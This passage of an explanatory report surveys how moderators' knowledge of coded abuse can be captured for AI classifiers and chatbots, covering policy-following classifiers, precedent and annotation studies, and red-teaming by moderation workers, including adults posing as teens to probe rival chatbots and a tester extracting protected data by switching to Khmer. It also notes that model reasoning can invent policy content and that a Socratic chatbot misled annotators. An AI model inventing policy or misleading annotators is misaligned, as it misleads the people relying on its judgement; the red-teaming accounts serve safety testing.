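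Both conditions fit a newly discovered code, which an operator could describe in a sentence on the day a moderator reported it. gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, so it would need a written description of the pictures in a fawn video. The model can show its reasoning, which might reveal whether it interpreted the new sentence correctly, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that this reasoning can include invented policy content.

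OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. This training could pass some of the experts' unwritten knowledge to the model. If the experts correctly labelled posts containing a code that the policy didn't mention, the model might learn the code or something about how such posts look. OpenAI has not said whether the experts' examples included coded abuse.

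In an internal evaluation by OpenAI, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the classifier was right about every policy it had received, so these scores understate how often the classifiers were right about individual policies. A classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

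OpenAI also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. This may be because labels convey distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. But a new code will rarely have tens of thousands of examples. More than half the coded expressions that Wan and colleagues found in Chinese reviews appeared only once.

These models need a lot of computing power, which limits how much content they can check. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, also says that pairing fast classifiers with slower ones is often the better strategy. This approach is sensible, but a policy that explains a code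 won't help if the fast classifier never passes on the posts containing it.

### A classifier trained to ignore cultural intuition

The company Zentropi designed its classifier, CoPE, to follow a written policy as literally as possible. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues trained it on policies that contradicted each other (*CoPE*, 2025). One hate speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibited only violent threats against a few, so the same post could break one and comply with the other. A model that relied on its general sense of what seems hateful would often be wrong, so CoPE had to learn to read the policy.

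CoPE has only 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and can run on a single consumer graphics card. On the company's own hate speech test it had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its F1 on harassment was 0.73. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it only in English and did not report separate scores for coded abuse.

This design limits how much of moderators' knowledge the model can use. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately excluded policies that required inferring an author's intentions, and wanted to stop the model from using what they call "cultural heuristics". Experienced moderators rely on these for much of their ability to tell a hostile use of "cosmopolitan" from an innocent one. CoPE should be able to enforce a rule that lists the surrounding words that make the term antisemitic, but a rule that only prohibited "coded antisemitism" would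 be a poor match for its training.

A good reason to accept that limitation is that a literal classifier gives a community more control, as long as its members can agree on a rule. CoPE's developers argue in Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* that even the leading general models tend to classify content according to their own safety training. Such a model might keep flagging a reclaimed slur even if a community's policy allowed its members to use it. Similarly, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed models' explanations more than their decisions.

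### Using disagreements to revise a policy

Experts can also use policy-following classifiers to find gaps in the policies they write. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat the process until they are satisfied.

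Comparing an expert's labels with a model's can turn tacit knowledge into text. Suppose an expert labels a post about juice boxes as antisemitic and GPT-4 labels it as harmless. The disagreement shows that the expert used knowledge missing from the policy. The expert can then add the code to the policy and describe the harmless uses that the classifier should allow. If the expert can't explain what made the post look hostile, the team has at least found a case that the policy doesn't cover.

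Chakrabarti and colleagues automated more of this work with a method they call Binocular Labeling. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reword it without changing the meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that used GPT-4, labelled the same posts under each version. The team then read only the posts that received different labels, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. People therefore didn't have to label most of the posts.

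The method is good at finding unclear wording, but it could easily miss an unfamiliar code. If GPT-4 did not know the code, it would probably mark the post as harmless under both versions, so the labels would match and nobody on the team would read the post. OpenAI's earlier method at least began with experts' own labels, so an expert who knew the code could expose the gap, but only by including a coded post among the examples. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for a newer version of the classifier, says that posts from public forums were labelled in a four-pass process assisted by language models. It does not mention insiders checking the labels on which the passes agreed.

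People who want to evade a policy will also look for cases its writers did not expect. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* points out that malicious users often imitate innocent posts, then complain of unfair treatment when moderators remove their posts. Some trust and safety professionals therefore talk about an "I wasn't born yesterday" test. An experienced moderator may pass this test easily but be unable to write a general rule for passing it.

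In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, including one on harmful body ideals and behaviours. The announcement, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because the work requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped decide what the policies should cover and which difficult cases to consider. The announcement does not say whether moderators or teenagers took part. Coded terms used to promote eating disorders would fit naturally in the policy on body ideals, and developers can add them if somebody tells them what the terms are.

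## Experiments in recording judgement that guidelines leave out

A glossary can record what a code word means but leaves out much of how a moderator decides whether a particular use is hostile. Researchers have tried several ways of recording that kind of judgement, but few of their experiments involved coded abuse, so most of the results apply to it only by inference.

### Asking about decisions instead of rules

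Moderators' general descriptions of their work can be misleading. *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a case study for the EPIC 2025 conference on ethnography in industry, describes a project by the consultancy ReD Associates and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 39 people, 26 of them volunteer moderators, from 13 online communities. Moderators spoke confidently about their rules but applied them loosely. A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks but had a channel where members could insult each other for hours, as long as they avoided racist slurs and bullying. All 13 communities had some time or place where moderators relaxed the rules.

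The researchers used four exercises to bring out what moderators knew but could not always explain. They watched discussions in moderators' private channels, asked moderators to talk them through a particular enforcement decision, had moderators map how they had developed in the role, and compared each community's official rules with its practice.

When moderators talked through their decisions, they gave details that guidelines usually lack. On a Reddit forum about gender and identity, a user wrote "I'm a real woman" in a long reply to a post about queer experiences. The phrase could be a sincere statement of identity or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked up the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities and removed the comment. On another forum, a senior moderator removed "snitches get stitches" despite believing the user meant no violence, because the phrase had started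 fights there before. Moderators regularly considered the post, the thread, the user, the community and whatever was happening on the platform at the time.

These exercises can record only what moderators can explain when asked about a concrete case, so they will probably miss cues that a moderator never consciously noticed. Abonizio and colleagues did not test whether another person could use the explanations to reach the same decisions on new posts. They saw two moderators draw different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community, so one moderator's explanation may not represent the team's view.

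Jigsaw used the findings to build a tool that scores comments against guidelines a community writes in ordinary language, so communities would have to write down much of what the exercises had uncovered as rules. The researchers ask whether such a model should follow a community's published rules or the norms its moderators enforce. On the UFO server, a model given only the published rules would probably have flagged much of the conflict channel.

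### Past decisions as precedents

Moderators told the researchers that they wanted tools to summarise earlier decisions in similar cases. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, had already tested a procedure of this kind, modelled on courts' use of precedent. Software retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The new case gets the most common decision among the precedents, or the closest precedent's decision if there is a tie.

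Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they frequented, and 60 crowdworkers rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written rules and others from precedents. Chen and Zhang repeated the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

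| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Crowdworkers whom toxic posts had targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Crowdworkers whom toxic posts had not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |

In the four groups where precedents helped people, they helped only when they were binding. After choosing the relevant cases, participants also gave their own decision, which could differ from the precedents. In those groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. In the r/AmItheAsshole group, by contrast, free decisions were 20 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference. The results in the other four groups may have arisen because people are better at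 recognising that two comments are alike than at deciding what to do about either. If so, precedents suit tacit knowledge well, because a moderator can match cases without explaining the match.

Some of the evidence from people is weak, since the r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang also measured accuracy on Reddit by agreement with the original moderators' decisions, so the method would reproduce any mistakes they had made. Retrieval is another weak point for coded language, because a hostile post about "cosmopolitan" bankers might bring up 15 harmless posts about banking, and no choice among them would lead to the right answer.

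For a chatbot, the cases would have to be requests, and the decisions would be about how to answer them. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to collect such cases and decisions, and they tried parts of it on legal advice. They started with 33 questions, many from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified details that would change which answer was appropriate, such as whether a game company's users included children. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions with these details varied. In the method's last step, members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each question, including a refusal, a specific answer and a follow-up question.

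Insiders could use the same process to produce matching harmful and harmless requests containing a code, which a reward model needs to learn more than the word itself. Insiders would also have to rate the replies, because members of the public who didn't know the code would rate them inaccurately. Feng and colleagues did not train a model on their cases.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours cases because people can often agree on them even when they disagree about broad principles or what those principles mean. Its author has since begun working with this team. Reclaimed slurs may be an exception, since the insiders in the study by Chance and colleagues disagreed about individual texts.

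### Reasons attached to labels

A precedent usually records a decision without the reason for it. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of showing professional moderators a reason beside each post. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with a general description of the rule, and a third with a structured explanation that highlighted the relevant words and stated their role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

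Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average time, while the general descriptions made no measurable difference. About a third of moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. 84% said they preferred the structured explanations.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moderators can use a well-organised reason quickly, but not that reasons improve their decisions. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because the researchers scored professional moderators against crowdworkers' labels.

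The experiment also did not record what the Snapchat moderators knew, because the explanations came from an existing dataset. The researchers edited some of them and deliberately included some wrong ones. Nearly half the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, including in slang and jargon. Highlighting also works poorly for coded harm, because the most important part of the meaning may not appear in the post. The Knin cartoon contains no word for "Serbs" that a moderator could highlight. Calabrese and colleagues note that other researchers have handled implicit hate by writing out the implied statement.

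Time savings alone would rarely justify asking moderators to write reasons. If a note took one minute to write and saved each later reader 1.34 seconds, about 45 people would have to review the same post before the note saved more time than it took to write. An explanation of a code could reach that point sooner, since moderators could use it for every post containing that code.

### Drawing out reasons in conversation

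The Tigray annotators taught each other codes by discussing posts, but discussion is slow. In an earlier experiment on group deliberation, some participants spent up to four hours on ten items. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) tried using a chatbot in place of fellow annotators. They instructed Claude 3 Haiku to ask Socratic questions and not to use outside knowledge.

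Each of 133 crowdworkers in the United States labelled two items, discussed them with a chatbot and could then change their labels. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence indicated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. When one worker called the review title "Love at First Sip? Not" sarcastic, the chatbot asked whether "Didn't Like This At All" would have seemed sarcastic too, and the worker said no. Questions like this could also help moderators, because the answers show which feature of a post the judgement depended on.

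Workers changed 24% of their labels on the task about places, compared with 8% in the earlier group experiment. Where the correct answer was known, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, compared with a rise from 47.2% to 48.9% in the group experiment. The larger gain was only eight more correct labels out of 71, and the two experiments were separate studies with different procedures. On sarcasm, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people changed their labels.

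The effect on confidence is more worrying for coded harm. Workers were very sure of 58% of their labels before the conversation and 85% afterwards. A chatbot that isn't allowed to supply outside knowledge can't tell an annotator that "Clean the cockroaches" refers to Tigrayans. It could make someone who took the phrase literally more certain of the wrong answer, whereas a better-informed colleague could correct them.

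The chatbot also sometimes told workers, mistakenly, that a sentence had to state the relationship explicitly, when an implied one was enough, and some workers changed their labels as a result. This mistake would matter for coded abuse, which usually depends on what a post implies.

A saved conversation with a chatbot can preserve a dissenting annotator's reasons even if their label is outvoted. But Khadar and colleagues warn that a language model may push people towards majority views, and that sending only dissenters to the chatbot would slow them down and so reduce their pay. They suggest giving every annotator the same chance of being sent to the chatbot, or paying for the extra time.

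### Writing a policy together

Communities can also use cases to improve the rules. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website where people vote on whether particular cases should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. The site alerts them when the vote conflicts with the policy, so they can revise the wording. If the vote is split, they know they disagree about the case itself, which rewording won't resolve.

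The researchers tested PolicyCraft with 68 students in two university classes, who spent three days writing course rules on generative AI. About half the students used a simpler version without the features for cases. In one class, 74% of the policies written with PolicyCraft won majority support, compared with 23% of those written with the simpler version. In the other class, the figures were 73% and 37%.

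These percentages make the difference in the second class look larger than it was. Students using PolicyCraft produced eight popular policies and those using the simpler version produced seven, but the students with the simpler version also proposed many more policies that failed. The full version of PolicyCraft also included AI writing assistants, so the cases may not explain the whole improvement. Instructors and outside raters found the PolicyCraft rules clearer and more nuanced, but also longer and perhaps too comprehensive.

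Everyone in these classes could understand the cases, but not everyone would understand a coded post. Someone who knew the code would need to explain the post before the vote, and Kuo and colleagues did not test how well people explain hidden meanings to each other. The finished policy would also keep only the agreed wording, so moderators would have to save the votes and discussion separately to know why members had made an exception.

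### Modelling each annotator

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that handles disagreement by learning to predict how each annotator would label a new post, whereas most classifiers learn from an average or majority label. The developer decides what kinds of people should sit on a "jury", and the software picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their answers and combines them into a decision.

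Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have produced by default, and changed 14% of the classifications. The 14% figure measures how much the choice of jury mattered, not how many decisions improved. The model predicted individuals' ratings more accurately than a standard model trained on combined ratings, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

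Keeping each annotator's judgements separate prevents the majority from overriding the one person who recognises a code. A developer could do the same with preference data and give more weight to raters who understand coded requests, but would first need to identify them. Datasets are more likely to record gender or ethnicity, which are unreliable guides to who will recognise a code, since one of the Tigray annotators knew the region well but missed the cockroach insult.

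The method also predicts annotators' answers without recording their reasons. If a new code appeared after they had finished labelling, the model could predict their reactions only from older posts, so it might wrongly predict that an annotator would miss the code.

### A worked example of a fuller record

In an invented example, the regulars on a gardening forum start calling beginners "teaspoons", meaning people too foolish to be trusted with a spade. When a regular writes "Someone fetch her a teaspoon" under a beginner's question, others join in until the beginner leaves.

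A moderator could turn this case into a rule against using "teaspoon" to mock beginners. An annotator could label the comment "harassment". The forum could also save the whole thread and the decision to remove the comment as a precedent. The table shows what the rule, the label and the precedent would each keep from a fuller record.

| Part of the record | Entry | Rule | Label | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
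| Meaning | A beginner too foolish to use a spade | Kept | Lost | Lost unless the decision includes reasons |
| Community | Regulars on one gardening forum | Kept if the rule names the forum | Usually lost | Kept with the thread |
| Hostile use | "Someone fetch her a teaspoon" | Kept as a general description | Kept as one example | Kept as one example |
| Harmless uses | Measuring plant food; beginners joking about themselves | Kept if the rule lists exceptions | Needs separate examples | Needs separate cases |
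| Cues | Reply to a new member; nothing to measure; others repeat the word | Only those the writer can describe | Mostly lost without the thread | Present but not pointed out |
| Date | Noticed in March 2026, checked in October 2026 | Often lost | Often lost | Kept |
| Confidence | High for the meaning, which three members explained; moderate that the pile-ons are planned | Lost | Lost if annotators' votes are merged | Lost |

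The extra detail would help with a comment such as "She'll need a teaspoon for that" under a beginner's question about feeding orchids. A classifier trained on the earlier label might flag it because the wording is similar. A moderator following the record would check whether there is anything to measure, and here there is fertiliser. If nobody else has joined in, the comment is probably ordinary advice.

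If the regulars switched to "thimble", a rule that named only teaspoons would no longer apply. A moderator who had read the record might notice several people offering a beginner the same uselessly small object, but they would still have to make the connection to teaspoons on their own.

A record used to train a chatbot would also need examples of how to answer requests. A moderator or other insider could write good replies to a user who asks what "teaspoon" means on the forum, a user who wants a teaspoon joke to post under a newcomer's question, and users with ordinary questions about plant food. Raters could then compare these replies with worse ones to produce preference data.

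### Training a model on the records

None of the experiments described here trained a general-purpose model on records this detailed and then tested it on new codes. Chen and Zhang put precedents into a model's prompt without changing the model.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) comes closer. It extends OpenAI's deliberative alignment by training a model to consider examples of correct and incorrect safety behaviour as well as written safety rules. The researchers use reinforcement learning on reasoning that the model generates itself, and report that this makes answers less harmful and reduces refusals of harmless requests. Moderators' records of codes might have a similar effect, but this is an inference.

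*CHAIRO* (2026) aims to uncover moderators' "hidden expert knowledge" from labelled moderation data. Its method fine-tunes a language model to find similar examples and derive rules from them, then uses those rules in a second round of fine-tuning. But a rule can fit the labels without being the one moderators used. From a few labelled teaspoon comments, for example, a model might derive the rule that the insult applies only to women.

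Adding reasons to labels does not necessarily solve this problem. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on posts with the targets and insults highlighted still struggled with combinations they had not seen. The models did better after training that included about 364,000 synthetic posts, in which expressions appeared equally often in every context. A single well-documented case is therefore unlikely to be enough to teach a model a code. Developers could generate more examples from the record, but people who know the code would have to check that the hostile and harmless versions were realistic.

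In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on labels alone and another on the same labels with full records. They would then give both copies harmful and harmless requests containing codes that appeared after training. If the second copy did better only on the recorded codes, it would have learned just the meanings of those codes, which developers could supply more easily in a prompt.

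### Objections to keeping such records

People sometimes make up reasons for a decision after they have made it. This is a serious concern because Abonizio and colleagues saw a gap between moderators' stated rules and their behaviour. A chatbot can make the problem worse by supplying the reasoning itself, as the one Khadar and colleagues tested sometimes did when a worker had only quoted evidence. A saved conversation could then attribute the chatbot's reason to the worker.

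A team can check a moderator's stated reason for a decision by changing the detail the reason depends on. If a moderator says a teaspoon comment was hostile because it answered a beginner, the team can show the moderator the same comment addressed to another regular and see whether the decision changes. A reason that correctly predicts decisions on new posts is useful for training even if it doesn't describe how the moderator reached the original decision.

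Records also go out of date. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that communities' norms shift, and binding precedents could make a system slow to adapt. When Kenyans began using "tugeges" more broadly, earlier removals in a database would have outnumbered cases with the newer meaning, so the software would have kept applying the older one. Courts can overrule old precedents, and moderators would need a similar power. Software could also favour recent cases, but this might leave too few to compare. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, accuracy was unpredictable when the software retrieved only one or three cases.

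The most difficult objection is that a detailed record could help people evade moderation or harm the community it describes. Abusers who read the teaspoon entry would learn which cues to avoid. A record of reclaimed language could help outsiders find and harass the people who use it. Jigsaw worried about misuse, so it offered its tool to professional trust and safety teams instead of volunteer moderators. Khadar and colleagues add that annotators may reveal personal information while explaining a judgement, and that others could use collections of arguments for mass persuasion.

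Restricting access reduces these risks, but it prevents many insiders from correcting mistakes. A platform could publish the general policy, give moderators the full record and ask a small group of insiders to review it regularly. The record should leave out usernames and private details that moderators don't need to recognise the code.

### What workers are owed for their knowledge

One participant in the experiment by Khadar and colleagues objected to the work because they felt it amounted to training the chatbot to take somebody's job. Most participants liked the chatbot, but this complaint deserves an answer. When a moderator explains a code, the company can reuse the explanation long after the shift, and perhaps after the moderator has left.

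The researchers paid participants for their time. Khadar and colleagues offered $5 for a task of about 20 minutes, and Chen and Zhang paid a base rate of $15 for 30 to 45 minutes. By contrast, a commercial moderator who writes records during normal working hours may fall behind on a quota. At Sama's 50 seconds a post, a moderator who spent ten minutes on a record would make 12 fewer decisions. Employers should therefore count this work as part of the job and lower the quota accordingly.

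Whether workers should also get a share of later profits is harder to settle. A company can argue that wages already cover what employees learn at work, and nobody can easily calculate how much one record improved a model. The argument about wages is weaker for volunteers, who receive none, and for insiders who know a code because people have used it to abuse them. A developer could pay these people as consultants, as it would pay a clinician who reviewed answers about suicide.

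Some contributors would want their names on a record, but others could face harassment if abusers learned who had explained the code. Contributors should be able to choose a pseudonym and still see how the company uses their work. Many of the moderators Abonizio and colleagues approached were uneasy about any connection with AI research. Developers should ask for consent before training begins, because deleting a record afterwards would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

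## Moderation workers as red-teamers: reports from practice

A moderator who cannot explain a code may still be able to imitate it. In red-teaming, a tester who knows how a group phrases things can type a realistic request and see how the model replies, without first writing a rule.

However, besides knowing the code word, testers have to phrase requests as real users would, and moderators mostly see posts, not requests to chatbots. Someone who has removed hundreds of pro-eating-disorder videos would still have to guess how a member of that community might ask a chatbot for a caption. Some tests also require the tester to think like an abuser. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red-teamers who adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to test whether a model would help create racist content.

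The tester then has to recognise a harmful reply, which may be courteous and contain no offensive word. Tests should also include harmless uses of the code, as preference data should. Otherwise a model that refused every request containing the antisemitic code word "juice" would get a perfect score.

### Where automated tests get their codes

In automated red-teaming, software writes the test prompts, usually using another language model, and a classifier or a further model judges the replies. This makes it easy to run thousands of tests. But the software can use a new coded term only if the term was in its training data, a person supplied it, or the software retrieved recent posts containing it. The tests on new Korean words suggest that training data alone will often not be enough, since models could define few of the words coined after their data ended.

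The judging model can also miss a code. If it does, or if the software never writes the code, the developer gets a clean result that looks just like evidence of safety.

One way to vary the prompts is to write them from the viewpoints of different personas, which *PersonaTeaming* (2026) is designed to support. But a persona described as a 13-year-old gamer will use only the slang that its author, or the model playing it, already knows.

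Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* that researchers increasingly favour automated methods for their scale and low cost, although people remain better at uncovering stereotypes that depend on context or culture. To combine the two, people who know a code could write a few realistic requests, use software to produce variations, and check that the variations still make sense.

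### Covalen's workers in Dublin

The best-documented example of a moderation contractor doing red-teaming is Covalen, an Irish company with an estimated 2,000 workers that moderates content and trains AI for Meta. In July 2025, the Irish news site The Journal investigated conditions for Covalen employees who were moderating and training Llama, Meta's language model. The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, published that November, summarises the investigation and reports that workers described increasingly distressing tasks, including pretending to be a suicidal person or a paedophile, to train Llama not to respond to such queries.

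The workers also said that Covalen had cut their meal entitlements and their time for wellness breaks. Meta replied that it required its contractors to provide on-site support, such as access to mental health resources, but this doesn't answer the complaint about breaks.

A former Covalen annotator gave a similar account in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* in September 2026. She had spent 14 months writing prompts and responses, which she compared to teaching a child to walk, eat and talk. Trainers had to "think like a predator". This is a single anonymous account, but it agrees with what The Journal's sources said a year earlier.

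She wrote responses as well as prompts, and a prompt paired with a good answer can be used directly in training. If annotators at Covalen knew a code, they could teach a model to handle it by writing such pairs, without explaining the code to Meta.

These accounts don't establish whether the workers had moderators' knowledge of coded abuse. A moderator who had reviewed reports of grooming would have read how predators write, while an annotator hired from outside might have had to imagine it. Covalen employed both moderators and annotators, but it isn't known how many moved from one job to the other.

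Contractors' work on AI safety has also changed since 2023, when TIME magazine reported on Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Those workers classified text they were given, whereas Covalen's annotators had to invent some of the worst material themselves.

### Adults posing as teenagers

In June 2026 WIRED reported on another Covalen project for Meta, known internally as Cannes. Hundreds of contractors created accounts for imaginary under-18s and used them to send prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. They copied the replies into spreadsheets. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that one round, which ended in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts, and that the project was still active on 21 April 2026.

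WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide or self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis.

Judging by these numbers, the testing was extensive, but they don't measure whether the prompts read as if teenagers had written them. The adults Mehta and Giunchiglia tested, including professional moderators, missed most of the risks in children's slang. If the contractors wrote the way adults imagine teenagers write, they would have tested how chatbots respond to open requests and learned little about coded ones. The published accounts don't mention any teenagers advising on the wording.

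Meta called the work a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it did not train its own models on this kind of benchmarking. Covalen, which described the project in an internal document as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking", did not respond to WIRED. Google said it had not approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini following its policies. Character.AI said the testing broke its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter.

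Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public red-teaming exercises, reviewed some of the prompts for WIRED. She objected to a long project using fake children's accounts and said that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour. Both sides may be partly right, because the same answers could help Meta protect teenagers and study its competitors.

One contractor said that colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED concluded that the prompts did not solicit such material and were not illegally obscene. It would have helped the contractors to hear this from their employer before they began.

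### From the spreadsheet to the model

Journalists have established fairly well what Covalen's workers did. Accounts from different workers agree, WIRED saw internal documents, and Meta has defended the testing of rival chatbots without denying it. Their working conditions are harder to judge from outside, because the evidence is mostly workers' complaints and general assurances from the companies.

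The effect on any model is unknown. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data from Cannes. For the Llama work, the workers understood their prompts to be for training but could not see which ones Meta kept. Meta has not said whether any of the prompts contained coded language.

A safer new version of Llama would not show whether the workers' examples helped either, since developers change many things between versions. Meta could find out by comparing a model trained with the examples to a copy trained without them. Neither a contractor nor a journalist relying on interviews can make that comparison.

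### The job cuts

In November 2025, Covalen told staff that more than 400 jobs were at risk, including over 310 held by annotators. About 300 redundancies followed, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. Union members went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition.

On 27 April 2026, Covalen called workers to another meeting and told them a further 720 roles were at risk. The Journal reported that over 500 of these were in AI annotation and the rest were in content moderation, quality analysis and management. Managers said "business conditions" had changed and the decision had nothing to do with performance. Covalen said it was consulting employees and supporting the affected teams.

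Meta said it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside contractors. Eurofound, the EU agency that records large redundancies, cites this as background to the cuts. That may be only part of the explanation, since about 70% of the roles at risk were in annotation. The Communications Workers' Union, which represents hundreds of the staff, blamed Meta's spending on AI. One of its officials told RTÉ that outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition". The union's members struck again for a day in May.

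Dismissed annotators may also find it hard to take their experience to another company working for Meta, because a rule makes them wait six months before joining one. The union asked Meta to drop the rule. Workers on a general employment permit have only six months to find a new job, so they may have to leave Ireland by the time the wait ends. Even if Meta's other contractors were hiring, they would then lose what these workers had learned about how to test a model.

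### Recruiting people for what they know

Organisers of red-teaming exercises publish more about their design than companies do. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They came from nine countries, including six from Japan, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). More than 300 people from seven countries took part in a separate online challenge. The participants tested four language models, including versions of Claude and Llama, for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages.

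IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes how the organisers used participants' knowledge before anyone wrote a prompt. In online workshops, the experts chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries. India's experts added caste to the standard list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The organisers also recommend consulting local people when writing the guide to what counts as a harmful answer, because the threshold for harm differs between countries.

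IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users, not attackers. In half a day, they obtained 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them from a single prompt. Some of the biased answers were favourable, such as those naming the South Korean province with the prettiest people, and someone looking only for insults would have missed them.

The 86.1% figure needs some care because the scoring system encouraged single prompts, which are easier to turn into automated tests. Coded harm that develops over a conversation would have scored lower. IMDA also reports that 69.4% of the successful prompts were in regional languages, and suggests that safeguards may be weaker there than in English. Its summary does not give the number of attempts in each language. If participants wrote about 70% of all their prompts in regional languages, the models would have failed about as often in English as in those languages.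 IMDA treats the results as indicative and acknowledges that participants' command of each language influenced the results.

Because human testing is expensive, IMDA plans to build automated benchmarks from the data. These are reasonable for repeating tests of long-standing stereotypes but less suitable for coded terms, because they would keep using the 2024 wording after users had switched to new terms.

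The next challenge, in 2026, drew more than 80 participants from 14 countries and shifted to the leakage of private data from AI applications. In one example from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant took over an hour to obtain protected data in English but got it immediately in Khmer. An IMDA official told GovInsider that safeguards that appear robust in English can fail when users write in regional slang. This is closer to the problem of coded language, but it is a general warning rather than a measured result.

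### Matching testers to the groups harmed

Singapore's challenge had no comparison group of outsiders, so it could not show how much local knowledge helped. *STAR* (2024) describes a design that includes such a comparison. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks concerning that group, and outsiders the other half. The researchers used similar matching for the arbitrators and for the annotators who judged the conversations.

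Matching by demographic group is practical because people can state their gender or ethnicity on a form, but it is an imperfect way to find someone who knows a code, as the Tigray study showed. For coded harm, researchers could keep the half-and-half design but assign testers by whether they can explain recent examples of the code.

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom people often stereotype as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. The derogatory term for these universities is "jibangdae". To select testers with experience of the stereotype, the researchers required applicants to describe how it had affected them. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express the stereotype.

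The red-teamers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many prompts came from things they had experienced or feared, such as discrimination in job interviews and dating. One who had worked as a private tutor wanted to know whether parents in competitive neighbourhoods really spoke about tutors the way older colleagues had described.

This is good evidence that people without technical expertise can turn experience into tests. The study included no outsiders, so it does not show that participants were better at this than outsiders would have been. Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But participants judged their own results, so a more sensitive person would probably have counted more answers as harmful even if everyone had received the same ones. The researchers also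 cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That could come from better knowledge, different values or both.

### What the work does to testers

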